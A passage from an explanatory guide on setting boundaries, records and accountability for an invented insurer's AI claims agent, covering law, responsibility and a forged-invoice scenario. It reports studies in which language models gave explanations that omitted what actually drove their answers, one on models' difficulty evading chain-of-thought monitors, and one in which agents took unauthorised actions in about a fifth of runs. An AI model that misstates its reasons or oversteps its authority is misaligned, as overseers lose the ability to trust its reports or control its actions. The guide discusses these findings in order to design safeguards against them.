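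So the claim should stay on hold, and the agent should do only what the hand-off allows in the meantime. When the deadline passes, software can send the claim to a named deputy and have the agent tell the customer that a person still has to decide and when to expect an answer. If the deputy doesn't respond either, the claim goes to the claims director. The insurer should also cap the queue, perhaps at 150 claims. Beyond that, the agent should stop taking new claims of the kinds it usually hands off, so that they go straight to the handlers and somebody notices the shortage of handlers.

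## What records the person keeps, and who reads them

When the invented insurer's agent hands off a claim, the person who takes over gets a note explaining why the agent stopped. The agent decides another 528 claims that day, and nobody looks at those unless a customer complains or an auditor picks one out, perhaps a year later. By then, the only account of the decision is what the agent stored at the time. So the interviewer has to find out what the handler's records are for before anyone designs the agent's records.

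### Going through a closed file

The interviewer sits beside the handler with a closed claim on the screen. For each entry, the interviewer asks who reads it, when they read it and what would happen if the handler left it out. Reviewing one routine claim and one that ended in a complaint works well, because some entries only matter when something goes wrong.

Suppose the dull file contains a diary date, a reserve (the sum the insurer sets aside for the claim) and a code for the cause of the damage. Without the diary date, the claim wouldn't come back onto her screen, and the customer would wait until he lost patience and rang. Without the reserve, the finance department would understate what the insurer owes. She doesn't know who reads the cause code, and she nearly always picks "14 – other" because it is the quickest to find.

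The interviewer then asks the readers the same questions, since the handler may be wrong about how they use the records. She may think her manager reads every note, when he only searches for the word "complaint". Finance may have used the cause codes for years to forecast burst pipes without her knowing. If nobody seems to read an entry, the project team still has to check the law before dropping it, because a regulator might ask for it only once in five years.

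In *"Good" Organizational Reasons for "Bad" Clinic Records* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described how he and Egon Bittner tried to learn from the files of a Los Angeles psychiatric clinic how its staff chose patients for treatment. The files often lacked the information. Garfinkel argued that the staff had sensible reasons for this. They wrote for colleagues who knew the clinic and could fill in the rest, and they also had in mind that somebody might one day use the file to judge whether they had done their job properly. Notes written for those purposes did not suit the researchers, and an AI agent that learns from a claims office's files is in much the same position.

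### What she keeps elsewhere, and what she never writes down

The official file is unlikely to be the only one. Asking "If you were off sick tomorrow, what would your colleague need that isn't in here?" is a good way to find the others. The handler might mention a spreadsheet of overdue reports from plumbers, a notebook and some emails to her manager. Each probably does something the official system can't. She keeps the spreadsheet because the claims system can't sort by overdue reports, and an email reading "Fine by me" may be the insurer's only proof that her manager approved a £4,200 payment.

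The interviewer should ask what each of these is for before copying any of them. If the spreadsheet contains customers' names, data-protection law may well apply to it, even if she considers it private. A column headed "Awkward" could also embarrass both her and the insurer. The company's promise not to discipline her over what she reveals should cover these files, although the company will still have to deal with the data in them.

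She also leaves some things out on purpose. The interviewer can ask, "What would you tell a colleague about this claim but not type?" She may leave out a suspicion that a customer is lying, because customers in the EU and Britain can ask for a copy of their personal data. She may avoid labelling a goodwill payment as an exception in case the next customer wants one too. Or her manager may have told her to clear the queue by Friday, and neither of them wants that in writing.

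Some of these omissions protect the customer, since an unproven suspicion can follow someone for years, but others hide something an auditor ought to know. The insurer has to decide which to continue, because an agent told to record everything might write "possibly dishonest" on the file of a man who only repeated himself. It's safer to have the agent record what it observed, such as mould in a photograph, and leave out judgments about the customer's character.

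### Different readers of the same claim

In the invented claim about the kitchen ceiling, where a stain appeared three weeks before the ceiling fell, the handler's whole note might read "Photos ok, spoke to PH. Paid £1,850." (PH is the policyholder.) A colleague who picks up the claim when the customer rings about repainting will know roughly what "ok" means, but will want to know what the handler promised on the phone. The handler's supervisor wants to know whether she had the authority to pay and whether she made an exception.

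The customer is getting her money, so she doesn't need the note. If the insurer had refused her claim, she would need a reason she could check against her policy and photographs, and instructions for disputing the refusal. An auditor who reads 50 files a day looks for the same items in each, so a completed field is more useful than a well-written paragraph. A regulator is more likely to ask about thousands of claims at once, for example how long they took and which customers the insurer refused most often. A judge may read a single file closely, years later, to establish what the insurer knew when it decided and whether anyone has altered the file since.

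If the agent writes a separate explanation for each of these readers, the explanations may contradict one another, and a customer's lawyer could use that against the insurer. The insurer should instead have the agent record the facts and reasons once, and produce both the customer's letter and the auditor's list from that record. The insurer can also limit what each reader sees, so that a colleague checking a repainting date doesn't see the customer's bank details.

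### What the law requires

No single law covers refunds, claims and permits. Regulation B, which implements the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is worth reading even for organisations outside its scope, because it explains in unusual detail what counts as a reason for a decision. It applies to creditors, whether a person or a scoring system decides.

*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, gives the rule's text with official comments. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must give the specific principal reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or a low score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered and, if a person made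 the decision, factors that person actually reviewed. According to the comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that it was too short.

The comments on mixed systems matter to any lender that plans to have an agent hand off applications. If an applicant passes the automatic scoring and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons have to come from the person's review, even if the score used the same factors. If the score is inconclusive and a person refuses the loan after a further assessment, the reasons have to come from both the score and the assessment. To comply, the lender must have recorded who or what made the decision and at which stage. It also can't give "incomplete application" as the reason when it had enough information to decide. An agent that answered "don't know" to one minor question and refused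 for another reason could easily make that mistake.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, the other recorded information they used, the notice and the reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. For most business credit the period is 12 months, and for larger businesses it can be as short as 60 days. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends.

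Two of the comments on retention let automated lenders keep fewer records, but they suit an AI agent badly. Under the first, a lender whose computer decides mechanically, using only the items someone entered from the application form, may keep just those items. If an agent also reads letters and bank statements, the lender should keep those too. Under the second, a lender needn't store a paper copy of a notice if its computer can regenerate all the pertinent information. A language model may word the notice differently the second time, so the lender should keep the one it sent.

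The 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change these duties. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes that took effect on 21 July. The amendments removed provisions supporting liability for practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants and restricted some special lending programmes. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended on that date, keeps the earlier comments on reasons and retention, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* keeps those on reasons.

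Older guides to the subject may also be out of date because, in May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its circulars on refusals by complex algorithms and on using sample forms to give reasons for a refusal (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) pointed out that the withdrawals did not change the statutes, the regulations or the official interpretations.

The Federal Reserve copy also contains a comment, relevant to interviewing, that a lender's "procedures" include its actual practices as well as its stated ones. If the policy requires written applications but staff also decide on spoken requests, the lender's procedure is to accept both.

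In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to nearly any organisation that handles personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An insurer's refusal to repair a ruined kitchen would probably count as a significant effect, while a shop's refusal to refund a £12 kettle might not. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

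In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be sufficient. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, and Britain rewrote its own version in an act that year, so lawyers should check the text in force before an agent starts work.

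The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life (SpringLex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (DATUREX, *Art. 19 AI Act*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU law keep these logs with their existing financial-services documents. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in the act's Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them.

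These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The amending regulation of July 2026, on EUR-Lex, postponed that start to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

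Annex III lists judging people's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't list home-insurance claims or shop refunds. The logging rules therefore probably don't apply to the invented insurer, but they would apply to a benefits office with a similar agent.

Insurers have their own rules, which vary by place. California's claims regulations require a file detailed enough to reconstruct the events, their dates and what the insurer did. A written refusal there must list every ground, with the facts and legal basis for each.

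| Record | Main readers | Purpose | Retention | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lender: application and information used | Examiner, court | Check the decision | 25 months for consumers | Regulation B, § 1002.12 |
| US lender: reasons for refusal | Applicant, then examiner | Understand or challenge a refusal | Copy for 25 months for consumers | Regulation B, §§ 1002.9 and 1002.12 |
| EU: information about a significant, solely automated decision | The person affected | Understand and contest it | No fixed period; no longer than necessary | Data-protection regulation, Articles 5, 15 and 22 |
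| EU: logs of a high-risk AI system | Technical staff, regulator | Find faults and risks | At least six months | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26, from December 2027 for Annex III |
| Invented insurer: decision record | Next handler, auditor, court | Explain and defend the decision | Seven years, by the insurer's choice | Local insurance and data-protection law |
| Invented insurer: spreadsheet of late reports | The handler | Chase plumbers | Until the claim closes | No duty to keep it; data-protection law limits it |

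The insurer chose seven years because a customer in England normally has six years to sue over a contract. If it deleted everything after six months, it could have nothing to show a judge. It shouldn't keep everything forever either, since European data-protection law requires a reason for holding personal data that long.

### Why an activity log is not a decision record

The software's log of everything an agent does may not be a sufficient record, though a project team may assume it is. Cheng and colleagues distinguish an activity journal, which records the agent's actions, tool use and any human interventions, from a decision journal, which adds the context, inputs, policy conditions and reasoning.

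Their example of an activity log comes from an agent that drafts emails. The entries include a request to change an event's date to 31 October, the call to the language model, the model's name and the wait for a person's approval. One entry gives the reason the approval step ran when it did. The agent was supposed to seek approval once it had generated the email, and the software concluded that this condition was met because the log contained an entry for the finished email. Nobody could tell from these entries whether 31 October was the right date, or why the person who asked for the change was entitled to make it.

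The log for the kitchen ceiling would show that the agent opened the form and three photographs, messaged the customer and sent £1,850 to her bank. If the agent paid somebody twice, an engineer would need those entries to find out why, but an auditor couldn't learn from them what the agent saw in the photographs or how it interpreted the three weeks. A decision record has to state the facts the agent relied on and where each came from, the rule it applied, why the rule led to that result, and the agent's authority to decide.

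Article 12 of the AI Act is also closer to the engineer's needs. It requires logs for identifying risks and major changes to a system and for monitoring how it works, so an organisation could comply fully and still be unable to answer a customer's complaint.

The insurer needs both the record and the log, partly because the log can expose a false record. If the record cites a brown edge in photograph 3 but the log shows that the agent never opened it, something is wrong. For that check to work, both need the same claim number, and the insurer has to keep the log long enough for someone to compare them.

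### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A language model will produce a reason for any decision if its instructions require one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues ran something close to Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other grounds for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

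Later models write out their working before they answer, but that working can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The working that left out the hint was longer on average, so an insurer shouldn't assume that a long explanation is a complete one.

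Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another part worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The students Nisbett and Wilson studied had likewise given the explanation an outsider would expect.

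*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers some evidence on the other side. It found that models had difficulty concealing what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without written working. That is reassuring for difficult problems, but a model can probably decide to pay for a burst pipe without any working, so it could write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The models in all these studies are now old, so the insurer can't assume that its own agent would do as badly, or any better.

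This is also a legal problem for an American lender, because the reasons it gives for a decision must describe the factors it actually considered. A sensible-sounding sentence that the model writes after deciding doesn't necessarily meet that standard.

The insurer can rely less on the model's account by making the recorded answers control the payment. If ordinary software blocks the payment whenever the answer to "Is the damage older than the reported leak?" is "yes" or "don't know", the insurer knows that this answer stopped the claim without having to trust the model's explanation. But the insurer still can't be sure how the model reached the answer, which may have been based on mould or on the customer's address.

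The insurer can check whether the address affected the decision by running the claim again with only the address changed. It should do this several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the answer changes with the address much more often than it changes by chance, the stated reason was incomplete at best. The test also provides the kind of explanation the EU court suggested, because it shows what difference a change in the data would have made. The insurer needs the exact documents, instructions and model version, and must run the test before the supplier retires the model.

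The record can prove which documents the agent had, which rule and limit were in force, what the agent told the customer and in what order things happened, even if nobody can establish why the model made its decision. It can also disprove a stated reason, such as a claim that the agent relied on a plumber's report that arrived two days after the payment. A person can judge whether the stated facts are true and justify the result under the policy. If the facts are false or don't justify a refusal, the insurer should reverse it, however the model reached it.

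### One claim, two records

The table shows the handler's note about the kitchen ceiling next to the record the agent would have to write on the same day. It assumes that a surveyor has confirmed the handler's reading of the plasterboard.

| Field | Handler's note | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | "Photos ok, spoke to PH" | Form: stain seen three weeks before the ceiling fell. Photograph 2: broken edge is white. Customer, Monday: stain came from an earlier leak at the bath; she had the bath resealed and the stain dried |
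| Still unknown | – | No plumber's report yet |
| Rule | – | Policy covers sudden escapes of water and excludes slow leaks (January wording). Surveyor's guidance: a white edge means the board was not wet for long |
| Reason | – | There were two leaks, and a recent one brought the ceiling down |
| Decision | "Paid £1,850" | Pay £1,850 in full |
| Authority | – | £3,000 limit per claim, approved by the claims director; £1,850 paid or promised on this claim and to this customer in 90 days; specification version 3 |
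| Who decided | Her login | The agent, with its model version; no person reviewed the claim |
| Customer told | – | Tuesday's letter, stored in full |

The handler left out the resealed bath, which explained the three weeks. She would probably agree that it belonged in the file, but she might find it odd that anyone wanted a note of her authority. Everyone in the office knows that she may settle a claim of that size, so her login is enough to show her authority. The agent's login would not be enough, because its limit may change several times a year and nobody will remember what it was on a given day.

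The interviewer can look for other fields missing for the same reason by giving the handler's note to someone in accounts and asking them to justify the payment. The accounts person might ask which photographs the handler meant, what was "ok" about them, what the customer said and who allowed her to pay. If the handler can answer a question from memory but the answer isn't in the file, the agent's record may need a field for it.

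Software should fill in the dates, totals, limit and version numbers from the insurer's own systems, so that the model can't misstate them. The model supplies the reason and the facts from the documents. The payment should wait until the whole record is stored, and after that nobody, including the agent, should be able to overwrite the record. When the plumber's report arrives on Thursday, it goes below the existing record with its own date.

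## Who answers when a decision is wrong

The agent's record of the kitchen-ceiling claim lists a model version as the decision-maker and shows that no person reviewed the claim. That is accurate, but it doesn't help a customer who wants somebody to correct a mistake. If the interviewer asks the handler who is responsible for such a claim today, she will probably say, "I am." She means several things by that, and the agent can take over only one.

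### Four things "responsible" can mean

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Courts later held him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the damage.

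An insurer needs to separate doing the task, explaining the decision, bearing the cost and taking the punishment. When the invented handler wrongly refuses a claim, she has done the task, and she or her manager explains the refusal to the customer. The insurer pays the claim late, perhaps with compensation. If she was careless, she may get a warning. An agent that takes over the task can also write an explanation, but somebody has to vouch for it, since a model's stated reason may not be the real one. The agent can't bear the cost or be punished, because it has no money or job.

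Organisations already separate making a decision from answering for it. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that Britain's rules for senior managers in finance have never required them to perform every activity personally. A claims director answers for thousands of decisions he never saw, but at present he can question the handler who made each one.

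### Asking about the last real mistake

The interviewer will learn more by asking about the last mistake that caused someone a loss than by asking a general question about accountability, which is likely to produce a description of the organisation chart. In this invented exchange, the handler had paid £1,640 on a forged plumber's invoice the year before.

| Question | Handler's answer | What the insurer learns |
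|---|---|---|
| "Who found the mistake?" | "I did. A month later I got another invoice from the same plumber with the same number on it." | Finding it depended on one person's memory |
| "Whom did you tell?" | "My manager, then everyone at the desks round me." | Her colleagues knew within minutes |
| "Who apologised, and to whom?" | "I rang the real plumber. Somebody had copied his letterhead, and he was furious." | A mistake can hurt people who aren't customers |
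| "Who paid?" | "The company. We never got it back." | Who bore the cost |
| "What happened to you?" | "My manager checked all my payments for a month." | The penalty |
| "What changed?" | "I stopped paying that plumber's invoices that morning, until I'd rung round. Now I ring any firm I don't know." | She halted payments herself |

The interviewer should also ask the person who decides now, "Who told you to stop paying?" She answers, "Nobody. I just stopped." The interviewer should record that answer even if it seems obvious, because the insurer will need it later.

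Going through a wrong refusal is also useful, because different people discover it and are harmed by it. The interviewer can check the answers with the manager and against the complaints register. If nobody apologised to the customer, the interviewer should record that too, because an agent built around the present process would not apologise either.

### What the insurer loses with the handler

If a customer complains in March about a refusal from November, the manager can ask the handler what she meant by "damp". The handler may remember or admit that she doesn't, whereas an agent will only compose a new answer when asked.

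She also minds being wrong. After paying a forger once, she checks unfamiliar letterheads more carefully without being told to. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found a related effect in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). People did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the computer. Fear of being wrong can also make people refuse doubtful claims just to be safe, so an insurer might welcome less of it.

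She also has something at stake. She could lose her job, and in Texas or Florida she may need an adjuster's licence, which the state can take away. An insurer can switch off an agent that makes the same mistake. That protects later customers, but the one with the ruined kitchen may feel that nobody has answered for the mistake.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. He reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they could know how the machine would behave and could control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, as can an owner who follows the manual. But a machine that learns changes its own rules as it works, so eventually it may do something that neither maker nor owner could have predicted or prevented.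 Blaming them would be unjust, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that any responsibility gap would come from human choices, because people decide how to build and use these systems and who will answer for them. The invented claims director, for example, chose to let the agent pay invoices without a check, although he could foresee that it would misread some, if not which ones. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people hold one another responsible in enough different ways to cope with these cases.

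Other philosophers think there are several gaps. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in blame, in explaining oneself to others, in public officials' duty to account for their decisions, and in people's sense that preventing harm is their job. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people will want to punish somebody for harm a robot does, even if nobody deserves it, and may then pick a scapegoat.

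For a claims agent, the critics seem right about explanations and costs. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning on the job, but an insurer can use a fixed version of the model, test it, keep its records and set money aside for its errors. The insurer still can't predict every answer, but it can pay for mistakes it didn't predict. Punishment is harder to settle, and Danaher's worry about scapegoats has already come true in other kinds of work.

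### Blame and the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that height. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

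Sometimes the operator has done something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little to stop them from growing complacent. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

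A company can create a crumple zone without meaning to. A note in the National Law Review advises employers to make clear that an agent can't be accountable and that the employee who deployed it for the task is responsible. That is sensible when someone chooses to have an agent draft a report and can read the result. But at the insurer, a handler might start the agent each morning because it is one of her duties, and on a careless reading of the advice she would answer for its 600 decisions a day.

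### What the law settles

The best-known case of a company trying to avoid answering for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but didn't get the reduction.

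The interviewer's questions fit this case well. The customer found the mistake. An airline representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline claimed it had offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. The tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. But nobody explained why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

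The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

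An insurer shouldn't rely too heavily on the decision. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline also never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. It lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have had a better defence. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually can't use that defence, because it owes the money under the policy however carefully it made the decision.

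Agency law leads to a similar result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition of an agent as a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. The definition comes from a summary of American law that courts often follow, although it doesn't bind them. A comment in that summary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the insurer can't treat its software as an employee who disobeyed. A human agent who ignores her instructions may have to compensate her employer, and the people she harms may be able to sue her as well, but nobody is in that position when the insurer uses software instead.

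Zhang and colleagues also found that AI agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs in which nothing blocked them from doing so. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent, depending on the model and the software around it, and setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest, though the study doesn't show that consulting was the cause. The researchers built the tasks from real cases of overstepping, so the rate on ordinary claims should be lower. But anyone who agrees to answer for an agent should find out whether software enforces the agent's limits or they are only written in its instructions.

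Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted." Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or try to show that somebody else was partly at fault, so an insurer and its supplier can each blame the other.

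### Named managers, and advice on agents

Those rules are mostly about who pays. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes a named manager responsible for each regulated area of a financial firm. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail* (2026) describes the managers' duty as taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules. To punish a manager, a regulator has to prove that he or she didn't take those steps.

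The Prudential Regulation Authority has already penalised one manager under the regime over a software failure. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many couldn't access their accounts. In 2023, the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. It didn't have to show that he had caused any of the faults.

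What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when software decides alone. *The Mills Review* (2026), commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review found that the regime works well in the operator, collaborator and consultant modes. In the remaining modes, people only approve or observe what the AI does. The invented insurer fits the observer mode, since people see most of the agent's payments only if they turn up in a sample afterwards. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, it is an open question how the duty of reasonable steps applies.

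Few firms have had to decide who answers for an agent's wrong decision. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. They mostly used them to support decisions that people made and carried out. The regulators don't want a separate senior manager for AI, so Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in many firms to fall on the head of operations. At the invented insurer, the head of operations and the claims director could each assume that the other was accountable for the agent.

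The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI before settling who governed it. When risks appeared, these firms had no clear route for raising a problem or challenging a decision, and fixing this later left gaps in accountability. The examples add no new duties, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), but they illustrate duties that already bind firms. TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) adds that insurers' boards and senior managers stay personally accountable for how customers fare, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

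Singapore's guidance on agents is more detailed but is not binding. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's media and technology authority, IMDA, suggests duties for leaders, product teams, security staff and users. Its example from the accounting firm PwC divides responsibility for an agent that drafts internal reports. The use case owner answers for human oversight and for whether the firm should use the agent, a risk team advises on controls, the developers build and monitor the agent, and staff must check a draft before using it. An insurer could copy this division, but it would also need someone responsible for compensating customers, because errors in internal reports rarely require compensation.

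### When it is fair to name someone

An insurer can reasonably give someone the job of explaining and correcting the agent's decisions even if that person couldn't have prevented them. But punishing that person is fair only if they knew the agent's limits, had the power to stop it, had time to review its decisions and could see its records.

Knowing in general that software makes mistakes does little to protect reviewers from being misled by it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent. IMDA defines automation bias as the tendency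 to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable before. It advises firms to teach reviewers how agents commonly fail. At the insurer, for example, the reviewer should know whether the agent checks that a plumbing firm exists.

A reviewer needs the authority to pause the agent as well as to reject a claim, because otherwise it may keep making the same mistake. She also needs enough time to disagree. In 2023, ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process let it pay for routine care faster. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's name on such a refusal wrongly suggests that someone read the file.

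The British Post Office scandal shows why the person who answers for a decision also needs the records. From 1999, after the Horizon accounting software showed money missing, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches. Their contracts made them answer for shortfalls, but they couldn't see the data that might have revealed faults in the software. In 2019, a judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions.

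IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, because a low rate or a short time may mean they are approving everything. The rate is hard to interpret alone, since a reviewer who overrules the agent on two claims in 200 may be inattentive, or the agent may be right 99 per cent of the time. The insurer can test this by mixing in 20 claims with known errors. If the reviewer catches 18, the agent is probably doing well. If she catches five, the insurer should look at her workload and training before it considers blaming her.

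### Forty forged invoices

Suppose fraudsters take out policies with the invented insurer in false names and copy a real plumber's letterhead. They send in four burst-pipe claims every working day, each with an invoice for £1,900. *The Mills Review* warns that AI is making realistic fakes easier to produce and harder to spot, and these invoices look perfect. After ten working days, the agent has paid all 40 claims, a total of £76,000.

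None of the limits stops it. Each payment is below £3,000, the names, addresses and bank accounts all differ, and £7,600 a day is easy to miss among about £540,000 of ordinary payments. The random sample of one claim in 50 has a 45 per cent chance of missing all 40 (0.98⁴⁰). Thirty handlers might have done no better, because each would have seen only one or two of the invoices. Software could easily have found the repeated numbers by comparing every invoice with all the others, but nobody asked for that check.

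In this case, the sample did include one of the 40. A reviewer spent ten minutes on it after the agent had paid, found nothing wrong and passed it. Hers is the only human name in the 40 files, so she is the obvious person to blame. But nobody had told her that the agent didn't check new firms, she couldn't see the other 39 invoices together, and she had no power to stop the agent. It would be fairer to question the claims director, who approved the agent's limits and could have asked what it did with an invoice from a firm it had never dealt with.

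The company discovers the fraud when the real plumber rings to complain. The person who takes the call tells her manager, who tells the project team. The team wants to stop the payments but isn't sure it is allowed to, and the claims director is travelling. By the time he answers two days later, the agent has paid another eight claims, totalling £15,200.

The project team had made a table of who would do what after a mistake. It appears here beside the handler's account of her own forged invoice.

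| | The handler's forged invoice | The agent's 40, under the team's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains? | She did, to her manager and the plumber | The complaints manager, from the stored records |
| Who pays? | The insurer | The insurer, unless its contract makes the supplier share the cost |
| Who corrects? | She did, by checking her other payments | The fraud team, which must also clear the plumber's honest customers |
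| Who may suspend? | She did, by not paying any more of his invoices | |

The last cell is empty because suspending payments had never been anybody's job. Each handler could just stop, so neither the claims manual nor the authority letters mentioned it, and the team copied its plan from those documents. The interviewer's question about who had told her to stop would have exposed the gap before the agent paid its first claim. The Singapore framework might not have exposed it, because it advises firms to have a way of taking agents offline, but its suggested duties don't specify who may decide to do it.

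The insurer could give the power to stop the agent to the duty manager on each shift and a named deputy, and let both use it without asking anyone. They should also be able to pause a single kind of payment, such as those to firms the insurer hasn't paid before, because stopping the whole agent would hold up the 528 claims a day it decides without a person. Only the claims director should be able to restart it. The insurer should promise not to penalise anyone who pauses the agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the duty manager may still spend those two days trying to reach the director.

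## Writing the boundary specification and testing it on past cases

The fictional insurer now has notes on payment limits, hand-offs, records and the duty manager's power to pause the agent. Someone has to turn these notes into one boundary specification, and a different person has to check whether an agent that follows it decides claims properly.

### From four sets of answers to one document

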